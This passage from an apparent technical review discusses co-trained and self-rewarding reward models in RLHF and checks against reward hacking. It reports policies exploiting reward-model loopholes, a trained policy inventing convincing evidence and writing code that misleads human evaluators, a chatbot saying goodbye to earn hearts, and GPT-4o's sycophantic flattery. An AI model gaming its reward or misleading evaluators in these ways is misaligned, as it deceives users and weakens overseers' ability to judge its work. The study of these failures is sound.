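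The results below are from runs with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The dialogue columns give length-corrected win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. For summaries, GPT-4 compared the policy's output with the original posters' summaries.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | Dialogue, Llama 3 (8 billion) | Summaries, Pythia (2.8 billion) |
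|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference pairs before the run | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on self-labels | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring head on its own labels beat the frozen reward model on dialogue but did 8.4 percentage points worse on summaries. Runs with GRPO showed the same pattern.

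The loss on summaries looks like the drift in the illustration, but self-labels may not have caused it. The reward model that got extra training before the run learned from existing preference pairs, not self-labels, and its policy did almost as badly. The only pairs Huang and colleagues describe for that training come from UltraFeedback, a dialogue dataset, which could have made the model worse at judging summaries. If so, the two declines have different causes. Alternatively, any further training may have easily damaged the original reward model, which had trained on summary comparisons. Training the scoring head on correct labels for the same summaries would help decide between these explanations.

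In ablations, R2M needed both the hidden states and the updates. On the Llama dialogue task, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate from 34.5 to 25.4 per cent, below the frozen model's 28.4. The win rate was 31.5 per cent without the pairwise loss and 32.3 without the entropy term. Each loss alone therefore gave at least about half of the full gain, and both train the reward model to be more confident in its existing ranking.

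It is less clear why the hidden states help. They follow the policy as it changes, which is the method's stated purpose, but they also give the reward model a second language model's representation of each answer. None of the ablations separates these two effects by taking the hidden states from a fixed copy of the starting policy.

R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy. The frozen model correctly ranked 72.3 per cent of 1,024 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Adding the untrained module lowered this to 68.3 per cent with Qwen's hidden states and 69.2 per cent with Llama's, but after the run accuracy had risen to 77.4 and 78.6 per cent. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 3 points, so the improvement is probably real. However, the pairs came from the dataset, not from the policy's late answers, where overoptimisation would occur. UltraFeedback's preference labels also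 come from GPT-4 rather than people.

Self-labels could raise accuracy if most of them were right and the hidden states helped the reward model recognise good answers. Labelling errors that left no consistent trace in the hidden states would tend to average out, but a bias towards length would leave one and so would persist. The dialogue results show no drift towards longer answers. Answers after R2M were about 8 per cent shorter than those after training with a frozen reward model.

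R2M's training loop uses no outside labels. The outside information is in the reward model's frozen language-model part, which was trained on preference data before the run and serves as an anchor. The reward model also takes hidden states as input, but these come from the policy, so they aren't an independent source of judgments.

### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made self-labelling prominent with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which one model acts as both policy and judge. They argued that human preferences may limit how good a model can become, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated answers, graded them when prompted to act as a judge, and was then trained on the resulting preferences. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on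 preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Both the model's answers and its judgments improved over three iterations, and the final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Humans supplied the outside information before the loop began, as written examples for answering and rankings for judging.

Later experiments stopped improving after a few iterations. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) labels new pairs with the policy's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable DPO has made an answer than it was under the reference policy. The length-controlled win rate fell in the third iteration for both this method and a baseline that used the model as a judge. With Llama 3, the baseline lost 2.6 and 4.9 percentage points on the benchmark's two win rates. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every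 iteration may have contributed. The only preference labels from outside the loop were those used for the first round of DPO.

There is also evidence from mathematics that self-judgment can remain stable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model to judge individual steps of a solution. The outside information for judging was a small set of examples provided at the start. None were added later, yet the model's judgments stayed good as its mathematics improved. Mathematics may suit this method especially well, because a model that learns to carry out a step correctly should also get better at spotting a wrong one.

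*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. Training then shifts probability towards answers the model already favours, and this can happen quickly. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. When $\beta = 1$, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals that same probability, so the result is to square every probability and rescale. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the penalty is always measured from the previous round's policy, the first answer's share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds.

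Updating the reward model on its own judgments makes it more reliable if the favoured answer is right. If that answer is wrong, the correct answer almost disappears after three rounds, and there are no outside labels to reverse the process. Training on majority votes can collapse for the same reason.

### A critic that detects violations but fails as a reward

A model can judge some behavior accurately and still provide a poor reward. *RLVP* (2026) uses a copy of the policy as a critic that checks whether an agent followed rules while carrying out a task. The critic could flag violations that were obvious from the text, but it almost always missed those it could detect only by keeping track of earlier actions, such as overwriting a file without having read it. Neither giving the critic the rules nor using a larger critic fixed this.

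On one set of tasks, the critic caught every violation that an exact rule caught. Training on the critic's judgments still had no effect, while training on the rule worked with every random seed. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the critic's false alarms (about 6 per cent) rather than to its updates. On other tasks, which depended on the user's intent, the self-critic was useful for finding violations after the fact, but training collapsed when its judgments were used as the reward.

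False alarms may do so much damage because even a low rate affects many groups of attempts. If a group of eight attempts contains no violations, a critic with a 6 per cent false-alarm rate will still flag at least one of them 39 per cent of the time. When nothing else separates the attempts, a group-relative algorithm will then push the policy away from an acceptable attempt. A self-critic lacks the outside information that an exact rule would provide, so a developer who can write such a rule should train on it directly.

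### When even correct labels leave the loop unstable

Outside labels correct the reward model only on the kinds of answers they cover, and the policy determines which answers those are. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies a reward model that retrains on the policy's answers with labels from the true utility $U$. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan show that the policy can still exploit the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the exploitative answers can reinforce the errors. In their small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility.

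Their explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update. A policy that took its own effect on retraining into account would maximise the reward model's score plus a correction. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction for an answer $y$ is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\; \bar g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla r(x,y)$$

The vector $\nabla r(x,y)$ shows how the answer's score depends on the reward model's weights, and $\bar g$ is the average of this vector over the policy's answers. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the reward model overrates an answer that resembles the policy's other answers, the correction is usually negative, because labelling that answer would lower the scores of the others too. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation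 of this correction to the policy's training as a penalty. The penalty prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Self-labels provide no such correction. If the reward model's own score replaces $U$, the difference in the formula is zero for every answer, however much the model overrates it.

### Kimi K2: a critic trained on checkable tasks

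The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several ways to bring outside information into a self-judging loop. Before reinforcement learning, Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion parameters, learned to act as a critic from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then ranks them by comparing pairs according to written criteria. Some criteria state general values for the assistant, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh most of these criteria against its own judgment.

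The developers also continuously update the critic on the policy's answers to tasks with checkable results, much like the mathematics problems in *Cooper*. If the critic wrongly approves a solution to one of these tasks, evidence from outside the loop can correct it. The training also covers the policy's current style of answer.

This design relies on the critic's skill carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. Some of it probably does, since a critic that learns to mark down confident but wrong proofs may also give less credit to confident claims in an essay. But a rule for checking mathematics can't determine whether a story is dull or an apology sounds sincere. For those judgments the critic still depends on its earlier preference data and the written criteria, and neither changes automatically when the policy finds a new way to score well. Developers should therefore test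 the critic against human comparisons of open-ended answers, because its accuracy on checkable tasks could rise while its judgment on open-ended ones gets worse.

### EvoRS: a stronger model repairs the scoring system

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed and changes its scoring instructions. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, scores creative writing and role-play by a 4-billion-parameter policy. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 checks recent answers and their scores for faults and proposes changes to the criteria, how the judge applies them, or how the system combines the results. The system rescores the same answers under each proposal and adopts a change only if it fixes the fault and preserves useful distinctions between answers.

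At step 25 of one writing run, GPT-5.4 found that the answers resembled templates and that their scores barely differed. The revised criteria penalised placeholder text, invented detail and visible word counts.

The final scores are averages from three other language models acting as judges:

| Training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
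| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| *EvoRS*, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final *EvoRS* scoring system used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Full *EvoRS* | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In the most informative comparison, the policy trained on the final scoring system from the beginning. That system contained every repair GPT-5.4 had made, but the policy ended slightly below its starting point on role-play, so the timing of the changes seems to matter. The repairs addressed faults that appeared in one run, and a new policy may have found different ones in the finished system. Frequent changes to the scores may also have helped in themselves, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

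Much of the judgment comes from outside the policy, although the paper's title calls the process self-evolution. GPT-5.4 identifies faults, and the scoring model is almost seven times the size of the policy. In a preliminary test, weaker or less compatible agents often failed to produce valid proposals. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with a weaker designer, so the results do not show that a model could maintain its own scoring system. No person labels anything in the loop, so a fault that GPT-5.4 and the scoring model both fail to detect would remain.

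### Warning signs

The reward model's accuracy on self-labelled pairs is useless as a check, because the model agrees with its own labels by construction. Developers need to track the score margins between preferred and rejected answers, the accuracy on pairs with outside labels, and the variety of the answers.

Rising margins are suspicious when accuracy on outside labels stays flat or falls. In the illustration, the spread of scores grew eightfold while accuracy dropped from 75 to 57 per cent. Margins alone are weak evidence either way, because a reward model that learns from correct labels also becomes more confident. The average reward is misleading for the same reason. R2M's reward model gave higher scores than the frozen one throughout training, and part of that difference may come from losses that favour confidence.

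The outside labels should cover recent answers from the policy as well as the original test pairs, because of distribution shift. Scores on separate criteria can be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gains under weak graders did not carry over to a panel of stronger models from other families. Stronger graders reduced the exploitation, but the answers still became less accurate, less concise and worse overall, even as they became more complete. Developers should therefore also ask people which answer they prefer overall.

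Uniform answers are a warning that the policy has settled on whatever the reward model scores highly. This uniformity may show first in the scores. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with fixed criteria for each prompt, the average checklist score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 over 120 steps. Over the same steps, the share of prompts whose answers all received the same score rose from 19 to 53 per cent, and a group-relative algorithm learns nothing from such prompts.

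Identical scores can also come from a scale that no longer separates good answers from very good ones, so developers should read the answers before choosing a remedy. If the answers still differ in quality, a finer scale or new criteria may restore the signal. If they are nearly the same, forcing their scores apart will only train the policy on trivial differences. In that case, it is safer to stop updating the reward model, return both models to an earlier checkpoint, and collect outside labels before continuing.

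## Testing a co-trained reward model on a new policy

A co-trained reward model can guide its own policy well and still fail with a new one, because it learned mostly from answers its own policy wrote. If that policy improved quickly, the training data contained few bad answers, and the reward model may overrate such answers when another policy writes them. Measuring the first policy's quality will not reveal this fault.

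Developers who only want the finished policy can discard the reward model. The fault matters if they plan to reuse the reward model, for example to train a larger policy or to choose the best of several answers.

### The retraining test

The test for this fault is to train a new policy without updating the reward model:

1. Freeze the reward model at the end of the co-trained run.
2. Train a new policy against it, starting from the original reference policy with a different random seed and otherwise the same settings.
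3. Continue well past the length of the original run.
4. At matching checkpoints, compare the true quality of the two policies' answers, using people or a judge that played no part in training.
5. Repeat with several seeds, because a single run may fail or succeed by chance.

If the new policy does badly within the original number of steps, the reward model worked only for its own policy or only while updates continued. A later decline is weaker evidence of this, because long optimisation can exploit any frozen reward model. As a control, developers can train a fresh reward model on all the comparisons from the run, freeze it and repeat the test. If the fresh model passes and the co-trained one fails, the comparisons were adequate and the problem is how the co-trained model learned from them.

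### Failures in games and simulated robots

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They co-trained policies and reward models on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the co-trained ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, it exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They saw only temporary drops of this kind during co-training, because new labels could penalize an exploit once it became common.

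In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such failures more likely. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short clips, collected in 50 equal batches during the run. The labels came from the true reward function, with some simulated noise. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, giving 50 retraining runs per length.

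Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. A developer who looked only at the original policy would therefore have chosen the reward models least useful to a new one.

The likely reason is the mix of clips used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps, the policy trained for 160,000 steps between batches, compared with 20,000 in the shortest runs, so it was already running well when most of the clips were recorded. Comparisons from a long run were mostly between good clips, while those from a short run covered the whole range of quality. A new policy starts with random movements, and a reward model trained on few clips of poor running gives it little useful guidance. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by adding poor clips to the data from a long run.

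A second experiment used a grid divided into two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes gave cells there very high scores. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble that averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so its benefit appeared only in retraining.

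These tasks are very simple, and in another small gridworld, training the original policy for longer did not harm the new policies. Failures may also be milder in RLHF because a new language model policy starts with the reference policy's sensible answers instead of random movements.

### How a reward model forgets

Both studies kept all their comparisons, so discarded labels do not explain the failures. A reward model that trains only on recent answers can also stop penalizing faults found in older answers, which is one reason Ma and colleagues mixed older answers into each batch.

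Suppose that a reward model adds up weighted features and subtracts 3 points for invented facts. Once the policy stops inventing facts, neither answer in a new comparison contains any, so the logistic loss does not change this weight. But many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If the shrinkage is 0.1 per cent per update, the penalty falls to 1.1 points after 1,000 updates and 0.4 after 2,000. Suppose also that invented details add 1 point to an answer's score for sounding specific, and that current comparisons keep the weight for specificity from shrinking. After 2,000 updates, the net effect of inventing facts has changed from −2 points to +0.6.

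The reward model's accuracy on its own policy's answers stays the same throughout, because none of those answers contain invented facts. If the reward model is a neural network, training on the new comparisons can also weaken its ability to detect invented facts, since the weights that detect one fault help to judge other things.

Specialising a reward model can be useful if only one policy matters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on one policy's verified image captions made it better at choosing among such captions but less accurate on benchmarks. The paper recommends testing a reward model on samples from the policy that will use it, so a reusable reward model would need testing on samples from several policies.

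### Reward functions that worked for new policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with retraining. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with a human-written reward function and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a fixed reference policy's. It then fits the correction to all the comparisons collected so far. Two extra loss terms discourage changes where the original reward function already ranked the pair correctly, and encourage lowering the worse behaviour's score rather than raising the better one's.

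The researchers trained new policies with new seeds on three of the repaired reward functions, and continued past the number of steps used during repair:

| Task | New policies at the original length | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic control | Near-optimal | No decline |
| Pandemic restrictions | Near-optimal | Improved |
| Insulin for diabetes | Near-optimal | Eventually declined |

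The original reward function in the insulin task put too much weight on the cost of treatment. The repaired reward function worked for as many training steps as the policies had taken during repair, but optimising it for much longer made the results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. This advice is hard to apply to a larger policy or a different algorithm, because the same number of steps may then optimise the reward much further.

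PBRR retrains in rounds, so its success does not show that co-trained reward models can pass the test. It also had advantages that McKinney and colleagues' reward models lacked. Its human-written reward function still gives reasonable scores where there are no comparisons, and every comparison includes behaviour from the reference policy, however good the trained policy becomes. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well, so the variety of behaviour may matter more than its quality. When the researchers replaced the human-written function with a random neural network in a gridworld, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. All these experiments used simulated labels, and the retraining test used only three seeds.

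A frozen reward model can also stay accurate as a policy changes. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic scored solutions whose final answers were checkable. Over 310 training steps, its ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones did not decline significantly in any run that remained stable. However, policies trained on the critic's continuous scores exploited its length bias and later got worse. Converting the scores to pass or fail kept training stable, but performance peaked lower than it had with continuous scores.

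### Learning processes that a policy can rig

The failures described so far can happen without the policy intending them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* what the best policy would do if it knew how its actions affected its final reward function.

In their theory, a learning process takes the complete history of a policy's actions and observations and gives a probability to each possible reward function. The process is *riggable* if the policy's choice of actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Write $\bar R_h$ for the average reward function after history $h$. The process is unriggable if

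$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R_h$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from every point in the history onwards. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the policy's actions can only uncover evidence about those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker earns 10 points and success as a doctor earns 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother costs 1 point whichever goal the child adopts:

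| Action | Points if the goal is banking | Points if the goal is medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better whether the goal is banking or medicine. But asking the mother makes banking the goal and asking the father makes medicine the goal, so the child compares a reward of 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

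If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process becomes unriggable, because each goal is equally likely whichever parent the child chooses. The process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the goal. Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn reward if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns reward, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

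The paper proves four results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best policy, if the set of possible environments is large enough.
- The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty.
- A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

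The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the matching process may use reward functions that nobody intended. For example, in the version with independent parents, if both say "banker", the matching reward function is 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward.

A learner may also avoid feedback. In a gridworld version of the example, both parents would say "doctor", but a child who asks neither remains evenly split between the two goals. The trained policy went straight to the money, which it valued at 4.9 points, but earned −0.1 by the medical standard it would have learned from asking either parent.

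Co-training is almost certainly riggable in this sense. Armstrong and colleagues say this of any process that people can modify while it runs, and in co-training the policy's answers also determine what people label. They propose using the reward function that the process would have learned under a fixed default policy. The closest equivalent in RLHF is to label only the reference policy's answers. This keeps the policy being trained from influencing the reward model, but it brings back distribution shift.

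The labellers' preferences may change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for this case and finds that each either is too cautious to be practical or may allow undesirable influence on those preferences.

### Ordinary training and two-level methods

PPO and similar algorithms do not search for the best policy in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because they treat the reward model as fixed during each update. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\phi$ the reward model's weights and $J$ the policy's average reward. If the reward model retrains fully after each change in the policy, the total effect of a small change is

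$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term describes how the policy's new answers would change the reward model. Suppose a change to the policy raises its score by 0.3 points under the current reward model, but retraining the reward model would then lower the score by 0.5. Ordinary training would make the change, but a method that uses both terms would not.

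Ignoring the second term leaves the incentive in place, and another part of the training procedure may act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. They set the learners to maximise reward only at the current step, so the intended behaviour was never to cooperate. Simple gradient training almost always produced that behaviour. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners often began to cooperate, especially in large populations. Some simple algorithms can fail even without population-based training, as Q-learning did when it kept cooperating in three of five runs.

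Developers of co-trained models select in a similar way if they start many runs and keep the one with the highest final reward. This favours runs in which the policy's answers happened to make the reward model score too generously, even if no policy was optimised to do that. Choosing the run by an independent measure of quality is safer. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in their simple tests but not in their simulation of news recommendations.

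Two-level methods deliberately include the second kind of effect. They train one model, the leader, while accounting for how the other, the follower, will change in response. In *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the reward model is the leader. The method calculates how a change in the reward would alter the best policy, and therefore the behaviour that people will compare next. On simulated robot tasks, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63 per cent. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every policy weight. For a policy with a billion weights, that matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, so large models need approximations.

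The policy can lead instead, as in STA-RLHF, described in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), and in the work of Gauthier and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues approximate the second term with a penalty on overrated answers. One version estimates the overrating by asking the labeller, and the other by checking how the reward model's latest update changed the score difference between two answers. They tested both on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, using a language model as the labeller. Excluding ties, another language model preferred the first version's answers to those from ordinary iterated training 63 per cent of the time, and the second version's 55 per cent of the time, though the second advantage is much less certain. The first version may have gained more partly because it had extra information, since ordinary training did not consult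 the labeller when choosing which answers to reinforce.

Letting the policy lead is safe only if the labels are accurate. If labellers overrate confident mistakes, a policy trained to anticipate reward model retraining has an additional incentive to make them. The theory also assumes that the reward model has a single best response to each policy, which is not true of large neural networks in general.

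### Keeping earlier versions useful

Developers should continue to train on old comparisons, as in pooling across rounds. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough if later comparisons greatly outnumber the old ones, so a fixed share of each training batch should come from the starting policy and the early part of the run. Developers should also hold out some comparisons from every stage, so that they can detect forgetting as a drop in the latest reward model's accuracy on the early ones.

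Saved copies of earlier reward models can serve as fixed evaluators. They take little storage space, and the current policy cannot influence them. However, they are not independent of each other, because all versions may share a mistake from the first labels. Early versions also had little training data similar to recent answers. The copies are mainly useful for finding answers that different versions score differently, so that people can compare those answers.

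Raw scores from different versions of a reward model are not comparable. The model's preferences depend only on differences between scores, so its average score can shift while its preferences stay the same. Normalizing the scores does not fix this if the reference examples keep changing. Ibarz and colleagues shifted their scores to average zero over all labelled clips after every 100,000 steps, so the same clip could receive a lower score as better clips were added. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by using one shared reward model for all comparisons between policies.

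The log of a co-trained run does the opposite, because it records each policy's score from the reward model of the time. In this invented example, both versions score both policies' answers to the same prompts:

| Reward model | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Late version | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The log would show a rise from 1.0 to 2.9, but scores rise by 0.8 in the early version's row and fall by 0.3 in the late version's row. The early version may be overrating answers unlike any it trained on, or the late version may have drifted. Human comparisons of the two policies' answers can show which version is right.

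## Checking whether the human labels can be trusted

Human comparisons can show which version of a reward model is right only if the labellers judge the answers well. There is a *prediction gap* when the reward model fails to predict which answer labellers will choose. There is a *judgment gap* when labellers choose differently than they would if they had enough time to reflect, the relevant facts and knowledge of how things turned out. Retraining, co-training and larger datasets narrow only the prediction gap.

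Fresh labels can close the prediction gap while widening the judgment gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy answers questions about long documents and labellers have three minutes to check each answer. They approve 40 per cent of wrong answers that make a plain argument and 70 per cent of those that include a made-up quotation. A reward model trained without examples of made-up quotations may predict 40 per cent for both. This error is useful because it means the policy gets no extra reward for inventing quotations. Once people label the policy's latest answers, the reward model correctly predicts 70 per cent for answers with made-up quotations, so the policy is rewarded for inventing them. If these answers then grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the wrong answers, labellers' approval of wrong answers rises from 43 to 67 per cent, although the answers are no better.

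This happens only with faults that labellers miss or like, not with obvious ones such as gibberish and repetition.

### A reward model that predicted users well

An experiment at Meta shows that training can go wrong even when the prediction gap is small. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a reply, which users did for about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot that were not trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

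The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested three versions on users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a message that closes a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn to users who had not finished, and both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was right that users would give more hearts. Hearts were just a poor measure of a good reply. (The helpfulness score is itself a proxy, from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.)

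### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the judgment gap on tasks with known answers, so that the evaluators' mistakes could be counted. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, another policy of the same size wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after PPO.

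The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, the other from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, on questions that both policies got wrong:

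| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely changed. The evaluators still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on each program than before. The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. An evaluator was certain that one program was correct, and it passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's.

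When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the policies became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The imperfect rewards therefore seem to have caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reading experiment was not ordinary RLHF. The software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the stories before and after cutting, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened versions as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could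 not recognise one, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because it reflects how people evaluate in practice, though their paper had not mentioned this.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time using full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original run ended at about 50 per cent. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the new model or the reasoning also had some effect.

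The critics did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would misjudge the more accurate policy's remaining errors. They also did not retrain the programming policy, for which the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Given the critique, Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how often standard RLHF produces misleading answers, but their evaluators did approve many more wrong answers from the trained policies. Developers should expect similar mistakes wherever neither the labellers nor the reward model can check the facts, as with a summary of a report nobody has time to read.

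### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

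OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

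The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the things such tests measure, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI observed the test results, the testers' unease and the behaviour after release, although it published no figures for them, but it inferred the cause. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Training the same update without the user ratings would test this, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

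OpenAI promised to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. In training, it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would address the judgment gap more directly than collecting more ratings of the same kind.

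### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

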